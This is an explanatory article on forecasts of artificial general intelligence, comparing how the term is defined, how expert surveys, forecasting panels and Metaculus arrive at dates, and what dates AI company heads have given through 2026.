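# When general artificial intelligence is expected, and whether it comes in information, physical and biological stages

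## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or filtering abusive comments. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have all predicted when AGI will arrive, with answers ranging from "it is already here" to well into the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is advancing, but a good deal comes from people using one name for quite different events. They differ on which tasks count, which humans the machine has to beat, whether it has to be cheap, and whether it has to do physical work.

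### What people mean by AGI

An early definition, from 1997, required systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes it alongside two later ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging", where a system matches an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", where it outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the three levels in between: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th) and Virtuoso (at least the 99th). The levels cover only non-physical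 tasks, including learning new skills.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because its subject is the mind, not the quality of the motors and sensors attached to it. It compares an AI system with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. It does not consider economic value, so passing would not show how many jobs the system could take over. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more modest and concrete comparison, in which a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.

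Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Dwarkesh Patel how he would test for human-level ability. First the system has to pass a very broad suite of tests. Then people look for anything that humans can typically do and the machine cannot, and if they find nothing, the system counts as AGI. Legg grants that they might miss a gap. The result therefore depends on how hard people look, which makes it difficult to say afterwards in which year a forecast came true.

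Whether AGI still lies ahead depends on the standard used. In September 2026, Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed it was (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Song-Chun Zhu, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, complains that most company people use the term to raise money, but he calls his own creation, Tong Tong, the first AGI agent. Tong Tong is a simulated child that began in a small virtual room with toys and now runs errands in a virtual town. From Zhu's description, it seems unlikely to pass any of the tests above.

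Large surveys of AI researchers have used other terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider whether such machines could be built, not whether they would be adopted.

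The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with professionals at their 2025 level, so later human improvement does not make the milestone harder to reach. A footnote on the same page instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", and top performance is much harder to beat than the 90th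 percentile. The panellists were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it first exists.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the much-discussed scenario *AI 2027*, has largely dropped the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones, according to a note in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Under the definition in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder (AC) exists once an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research, which requires matching the best human researcher in research taste, the group's term for judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in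 almost every kind of intellectual work, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Commentators often shorten the definition of TED-AI. The newsletter thezvi describes it as AI that could automate all white-collar work, but the model's definition is a system that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The definitions also limit computing power. An AC may use 5% of its company's supply and an SAR 1%, while a TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. An SAR need not be able to draft a contract or read an X-ray, so it is not general in the ordinary sense. Forecasters watch for it because a company that had one could use it to build better systems, including a TED-AI.

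| Milestone | Who uses it | Tasks that count | Human yardstick | Does cost count? | Does bodily work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (2018 charter) | OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", with no level stated | No | Not ruled out |
| AGI (five levels) | Google DeepMind | A wide range of non-physical tasks | From unskilled people up to all skilled adults | No | No |
| AGI (2025 definition) | *A Definition of AGI* | Core cognitive abilities | A well-educated individual | No | No |
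| Minimal AGI | Shane Legg | Cognitive tasks people typically do | Most people | No | No |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Yes: cheaper than people | Yes, on a plain reading |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes: cheaper than people | Yes |
| AGI (LEAP) | Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Yes: up to five times human cost | No |
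| AC | AI Futures Project | Software engineering at an AI company | The company's human coders | Yes, as a share of computing power | No |
| SAR | AI Futures Project | AI research | The company's best researcher | Yes, as a share of computing power | No |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks; 95% of US remote jobs in the model | Top experts | Yes, as a share of computing power | No |

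### One system, several verdicts

Suppose that human work consists of 100 kinds of task and that 30 of them, such as laying bricks, drawing blood and wiring a house, need hands. A company then releases a digital system that beats everyone alive at the other 70. This system is AGI under a definition that covers only non-physical work, but not under one that requires 95 of the 100 tasks, because it would still have to do 25 of the physical ones. Two forecasters using these definitions could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

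Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition is less clear. Seventy out of 100 kinds of task is "most" by count, but the system would fall short if the 30 manual kinds made up more than half of the economy's output by value. LEAP's definition and HLMI also set different limits on cost. If the system cost four times as much as the people it replaces, it would meet LEAP's limit but not HLMI's, even on desk work.

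The share of tasks that a definition requires can by itself make a large difference to the forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw even odds that AI would be capable of 90% of the tasks humans are paid to do within 25 years, and of 99% within 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the wait. The dates are now stale, but the sensitivity still matters whenever a definition contains "most", "virtually all" or "every".

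An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive close together. Yet respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. The researchers do not know why. Respondents may have considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks, or they may have forecast adoption rather than feasibility. The FAOL group had also just considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which may have made full automation seem further off.

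Physical work may explain part of the seventy-year gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, given another answer in the same survey. Asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, respondents most often picked one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Plumbers and electricians were not among the five most common categories.

### How a forecast is stated

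A complete forecast is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. People usually report a few points on it. The median date is the year the curve reaches 50%, and the spread is the time between an early point and a late one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* records the curve that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave for the Automated Coder in December 2025: a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He has since moved to earlier dates. In the December forecast, the first two points are five years apart and the last two are more than fifty years apart. This is natural, because the event cannot happen before today but can be delayed almost without limit. Reporting only the median, 2032, would leave out both the spread and its lopsided shape.

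The wording of the question also changes the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the researchers gave both equal weight. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average crossed 50% in 2047, which need not be the date a typical respondent would have named.

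Many forecasts are also conditional. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project's later forecast of an SAR in 2027, as thezvi reports it, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments halted frontier development, that condition would not hold, so the lack of an SAR in 2027 would not make the forecast wrong.

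LEAP's condition is easier to miss, and it has arithmetic consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050, but only on the supposition that the panel agrees AGI exists at some point before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is then 80% of 50%, or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional curve has to climb to 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The institute puts that curve at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between the two crosses 62.5% in about 2057. So the date at which these experts consider AGI as likely as not is some seven years later than the one that people will quote. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same expert.)

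All of this makes "AGI in 2030" ambiguous. It may mean a 50% chance by 2030, or that 2030 is the single most likely year, which is a much weaker claim. For example, a forecaster might give 15% to 2030, more than to any other year, with 20% on the years before and 65% on the years after. Her most likely year is 2030, but she gives only a 35% chance of AGI by the end of it.

This confusion followed *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at publication that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028, and that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still his most likely year. When the group revised its model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the timeline had slipped from 2027 and that Kokotajlo now put it at "around 2030". Measured from his earlier median, the forecast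 had moved by closer to two years than three, though the two articles may not be referring to quite the same milestone.

The phrase may also report a company's target, which carries no probability. A firm can aim for 2030 while its engineers privately put the odds of success at one in five. Even when a company does make a prediction, outsiders may have to define its terms before events can prove it true or false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but first has to work out what the company's term "powerful AI" would mean in practice.

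Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University expects AI to reach human level first with information, then in the physical world, and then in biology. Some engineers already treat the physical stage as a separate goal. *Physical AI* (2026) calls it "Physical AGI", a system that acts effectively across tasks, surroundings and robot bodies without a redesign for each new job. Most of the milestones in the table leave out physical work. Dates for TED-AI, and for AGI as LEAP defines it, are for work with information, while a date for FAOL also depends on when physical jobs such as truck driving and surgery can be automated.

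## What dates do AI researchers and forecasting panels give?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. In the first round, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2061. In the latest round, the date was 2042. The questions barely changed between rounds, so either researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered.

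### Who AI Impacts asks

Researchers are invited if they published at a leading AI venue the year before. Until 2022 that meant two conferences. In 2023 the group widened the pool to six venues, and the number of participants rose from about 700 to 2,778, according to AI Impacts. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that invitations went to 19,874 email addresses and 2,052 people replied. The survey team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

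The share of invited people who responded fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%, both for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL), where machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the next two rows from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio. (Portfolio has 2059 for the 2022 round, where AI Impacts had earlier reported 2060.)

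| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years from HLMI to FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 | About 75 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved, so the expected wait shortened by about a year each year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that is consistent with this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task, or almost every task, that people can do now. The researchers also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. The group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily be chance.

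The date then moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were only about fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that time. It seems likely that ChatGPT and the models that followed it changed people's minds, though the wider pool of venues makes it harder to be sure. In the next round, the date moved another five years earlier.

The combined HLMI date has become earlier in all three repeats of the survey. A forecaster who has taken account of everything she knows should not be able to guess the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to choose an earlier date next year, she should choose it now. Three revisions are too few to prove that researchers keep making the same mistake, but they are a reason to doubt that the date will stay at 2042. The people who gave that date had also not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

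Readers can infer little from a 50% date about the risk of a much earlier arrival. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, twenty years before its 50% date.

### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, as years or as probabilities, depending on which of the two wordings described earlier they get. Respondents see only a random selection of the questions, so the 2047 date is based on 1,714 answers, although the survey had 2,778 participants, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

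AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to each person's answers. This standard statistical curve starts at zero today, rises, and flattens out as it approaches 100%. One number sets its shape and another sets how far it stretches along the time axis. Two numbers usually cannot match three answers exactly, so the fitted curve is a compromise. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 that passes through her middle answer reaches 10% after 4.8 years, close to her answer, but reaches 90% after only 35. With a shape of 1.5, the curve matches her last answer but reaches 10% after 3.7 years.

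AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves, year by year. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the combined curve gives even odds by 2040, although three of the five think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then. If AI Impacts used the middle answer instead of the average, the chance by 2040 would be 40% and the headline date would be later.

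Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps, fitting and combining, require judgement calls. Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the combined forecast rules out the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

The two ways of asking also complicate comparisons with older polls. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075, based on answers collected in 2012 and 2013. The agreement with the recent estimate of 2042 is mostly a coincidence, because Müller and Bostrom asked a different question. They asked only for years, the wording that produces earlier dates, and their machine had to do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than doing every task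 better and more cheaply.

### Why every job comes decades after every task

In the latest round, FAOL reached even odds 56 years after HLMI. On the definitions, it should not come later at all, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. For any year *t*:

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

The combined answers broke this rule in all four rounds. This doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted herself, because AI Impacts asked some respondents the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI and differed mainly in which question they were asked.

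In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi writes that if respondents meant their dates literally, machines would be able to do everything better than people, including AI research, two human generations before they could do every job. He suspects that respondents did not think about it very hard.

The explanations given earlier are still guesses, and Portfolio reports that the researchers could not explain the gap in the latest round either. The word "occupation" may contribute, because a reader who sees "every occupation" may look for the job that will be automated last, such as judge or nurse, while "every task" brings no particular person to mind.

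We cannot tell from the survey which of the two dates is closer to the truth, and quoting only 2042 means choosing the wording that gives the earlier answer. The direction of change is more reliable than either date, because AI Impacts used the same wording each time. Since 2022, the HLMI date has moved 18 years earlier and the FAOL date 66 years earlier.

Another pair of answers from the December 2024 round is also in a strange order. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. That is twelve years after machines are supposed to be better than people at everything. Strictly speaking, the two dates can both be right, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at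 a problem that has defeated all of them. It would be odd, though, for such machines to need another twelve years. (Todd thinks that AI probably solved one of these problems in September 2026, although mathematicians have not formally validated the result.)

### Are today's methods enough?

Forecast dates do not show how researchers expect the field to reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about this in a survey published in March 2025. Most respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This does not imply that AGI is far away, because someone can expect current methods to fail and also expect researchers to find better ones soon.

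Some researchers seem to believe both that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years and that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. It also reports that 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to more than 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers.

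The median respondent in the Cybernews poll expects AGI in three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031, over a decade before the HLMI date. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since Cybernews left out physical work and required only the ability of one well-trained person. With only 103 researchers in the poll, each percentage could also be off by about ten points, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

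### What forecasting panels expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. Its AGI question ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. As calculated earlier, someone who holds both expert medians gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

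The size of this correction depends on how likely a person thinks AGI is to arrive before 2100. If she gives that a probability *p*, she reaches even odds overall when her conditional curve reaches 0.5/*p*. That is 62.5% if *p* is 80%, but 83% if *p* is 60%, which comes many years later on the curve. If *p* is below 50%, she has no median date this century, even though she can still answer "2050" to the conditional question.

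LEAP's experts reach even odds of AGI in about 2057, surprisingly fifteen years after the AI Impacts researchers' date for HLMI. They also answered more than a year later, when AI systems were considerably better. LEAP's AGI should arrive before HLMI because it is an easier milestone, which leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. A machine that qualified as HLMI would almost certainly qualify as AGI for LEAP once it was on sale.

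The gap may arise partly because LEAP asks when panellists will agree, and agreement could lag behind the technology. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the definitions may not explain any of it.

Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked experts what share of panellists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after criticism from a forum user called titotal. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The 2026 question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than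 half of the panel will agree.

The experts behind LEAP's medians also disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. If the experts all adopted the average view, the variance would halve, but the standard deviation, which is measured in years for a question about dates, would shrink by only about 30%.

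Superforecasters mostly come from outside the field, but in this wave they expected faster progress than the experts, both on AGI and on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

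### Metaculus and its model car

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts. It combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Two of its questions are about general AI, and both use a list of tests instead of a definition.

For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation;
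- get at least 90% on a test of common sense that involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The criteria in the question about the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound. It must also score highly on a large set of exam questions and on programming problems like those in job interviews. Finally, it must assemble a detailed model car, a one-eighth-scale Ferrari or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. Its developers may give it suitable robotic arms and hands, but it must work on its own.

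On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general system, from about 1,900. The second question's requirement to assemble a model car probably accounts for much of the four-year gap, but its harder Turing test could too, and the median doesn't show how much each adds. The gap is therefore not a clean measure of the extra time needed for robotics, though it is sometimes treated as one.

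Both medians used to be much later. In 2020 forecasters thought the first general system was around fifty years away, but by the end of 2024 their median date had moved up to about 2031. The weakly general date moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s in the first half of 2022 alone. Since then the forecasts have changed far less. Forecasters expected a six-year wait in 2022 and a two-year wait by 2026, so their predicted date stayed at 2028.

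Both lists require much less than HLMI. A system could pass every test, including assembling a model car, and still be unable to do most physical jobs, such as looking after a patient or repairing a boiler. That helps to explain why Metaculus's dates are so early. But they could turn out to be too late, because they depend partly on whether anyone organises a suitable Turing test, and the Loebner Prize no longer runs.

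### Who answers, and how long ago

| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047 if before 2100 |
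| Metaculus forecasters | Up to July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Up to July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AGI, intellectual tasks | About 2029 to 2031 |

In October 2026 the AI Impacts answers were 22 months old, LEAP's about five months and Metaculus's a little over two. AI can advance a lot in five months. LEAP's three groups expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours with 80% success. Lee notes that METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

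Who is surveyed can affect the forecast even more than when the survey takes place. In the 2016 round, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, although they all published at the same two conferences.

People who work specifically on AGI tend to give early dates and seem keener to answer surveys. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's poll was the most eager to respond and typically predicted the earliest arrival. Of the poll's 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found in 2018 that forecasts differed significantly depending on which conference a person was attending.

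AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting authors from across the field, but not all of them reply. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because the check can compare people by characteristics known for everyone on the mailing list, but not by the opinions of those who never replied.

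With a response rate of 10%, a modest difference in opinion between those who answered and those who did not would have a large effect on the result. Suppose those who answered give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on average, and those who did not would have said 35%. The average for everyone invited would then be 36.5% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 35), and the median date would be well after 2042.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But the latest AI Impacts survey could be biased the other way. Portfolio reports that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If those researchers are nearly as confident as their employers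 are in public, including more of them would have made the survey's date earlier.

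## What dates do the heads of AI companies give?

Most heads of AI companies expect AGI, or something close to it, between 2027 and 2030. That is earlier than the 2042 date AI researchers gave for HLMI and the 2050 date LEAP's experts gave for AGI. Company heads rarely state a probability or describe a test. They say "two to three years" in an interview, so anyone comparing their forecasts has to convert them into calendar years and work out what each speaker meant.

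### How Demis Hassabis's date has moved

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it day to day until August 2026. He is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026). In May 2023 he thought human-level AI could be just a few years away (Bove, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, 2023). In January 2025 he said it was "probably three to five years" away, or 2028 to 2030 (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025).

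Then his date moved later. By December 2025 he was saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He gave the same range at Davos in January 2026, which would mean 2031 to 2036. In May he told Axios that he expected AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029 (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). The same week he told a Stanford audience that it was about 2030, give or take a year (McDowell, 2026). In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029.

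He said in that last interview, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." This is true of 2026, but the October date falls within the range he gave in January 2025.

News outlets disagree about how far his forecast moved in 2026 because they measure from different starting points. The Wall Street Journal gives his earlier forecast as three to five years, while The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite longer ones from Davos and from a summit in India in February. Three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, the same range he gave at Stanford. His forecast moved by about a year if measured from May, and by about five years if measured from Davos.

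Hassabis's definition may also have changed. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, treats the Davos and Stanford forecasts as contradictory. At Davos, Hassabis wanted a system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new kind of art. He then added "physical intelligence", meaning bodily control like an athlete's, and said that robotics was still far from it. In January 2025 he had mentioned only cognitive abilities, and accounts of the October interview also describe only human-level cognition. Leaving out the body could therefore explain some of the difference between his early and late dates, but not all of it, because at Davos he also said that AI was nowhere near human creativity.

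He gives other reasons for the change. He told Axios that he had become more confident that the industry was on the right technical path, and pointed to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. He still sees gaps. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. (Continual learning means that a system keeps what it learns from new experience, as a person does, instead of having its knowledge fixed in training.)

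### Amodei, Altman, Musk and Legg

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to talk about "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Quartz describes this as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. At Davos in January 2025, he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A year later, he wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

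Amodei gave Patel two forecasts in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, and also thought it might come in one to three. People usually quote the shorter forecast, but it is closer to a hunch than the confident forecast for 2036. Someone could hold both views and still think 2030 more likely than 2028.

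Amodei bases his forecast on a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new techniques matter less than the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that continues to work at larger scale. He told Patel that AI had since advanced roughly as he expected, from the level of a good school pupil to that of a good undergraduate, and then to some doctoral and professional work. He also thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, benefits from scale in the same way as the earlier stage of training. Without that benefit, his date would lose much of its support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he considers powerful AI likely if scaling continues to work for another year or two.

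Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Bloomberg in early 2025 that AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidency ends in January 2029. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI also says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and it resembles the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone more than AGI.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gives the earliest dates. In late 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo. By early 2026 he was predicting AGI by the end of that year and superintelligence by 2027, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

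Shane Legg's forecast is more useful because it has both a milestone and a probability. For many years he gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2028, and more recently he applied those odds to minimal AGI, the lower of his two thresholds. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%. If he meant "before 2028" literally, the deadline was thirteen months away. Legg's date fits reasonably well with Hassabis's slightly later one, since Hassabis requires the scientific and artistic invention that Legg reserves for full AGI.

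The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich offers no definition or calculation, only the observation that AI is advancing very fast. In a year's time, one reader could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and the prediction would not settle the argument. Lee also considers a defence of leaving the definition out, which is that nobody agrees on one and choosing one largely decides the answer. That is a good reason to give a separate date for each of several definitions, but it does little to justify a single date with no definition.

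### People who expect it later

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before starting his own company, does not think large language models lead to human-level intelligence. He called them "not a viable path" in a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy. He has long argued that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, so it cannot reliably plan actions there. He wants to build "world models" that learn this from video and other sensory data. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagrees. He is sure large models will be a key component of AGI, and thinks the only open question is whether AGI will need others.

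Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents still could not learn continually or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. Hassabis also says that current systems lack continual learning. The two men disagree mainly about how long the problems will take to fix, which is hard to settle with evidence about current systems.

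Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told NBC News in late 2025 that current methods alone would not reach AGI. He pointed to how complicated training is and how much of it people still do by hand. This argument weakens as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say is happening.

Chinese company heads have often been more cautious in public. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said at a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. He said the best models were far from human intelligence and nobody knew how to close the gap. Li was talking about models that are now more than two years old, so his remark is poor evidence of what he would say today.

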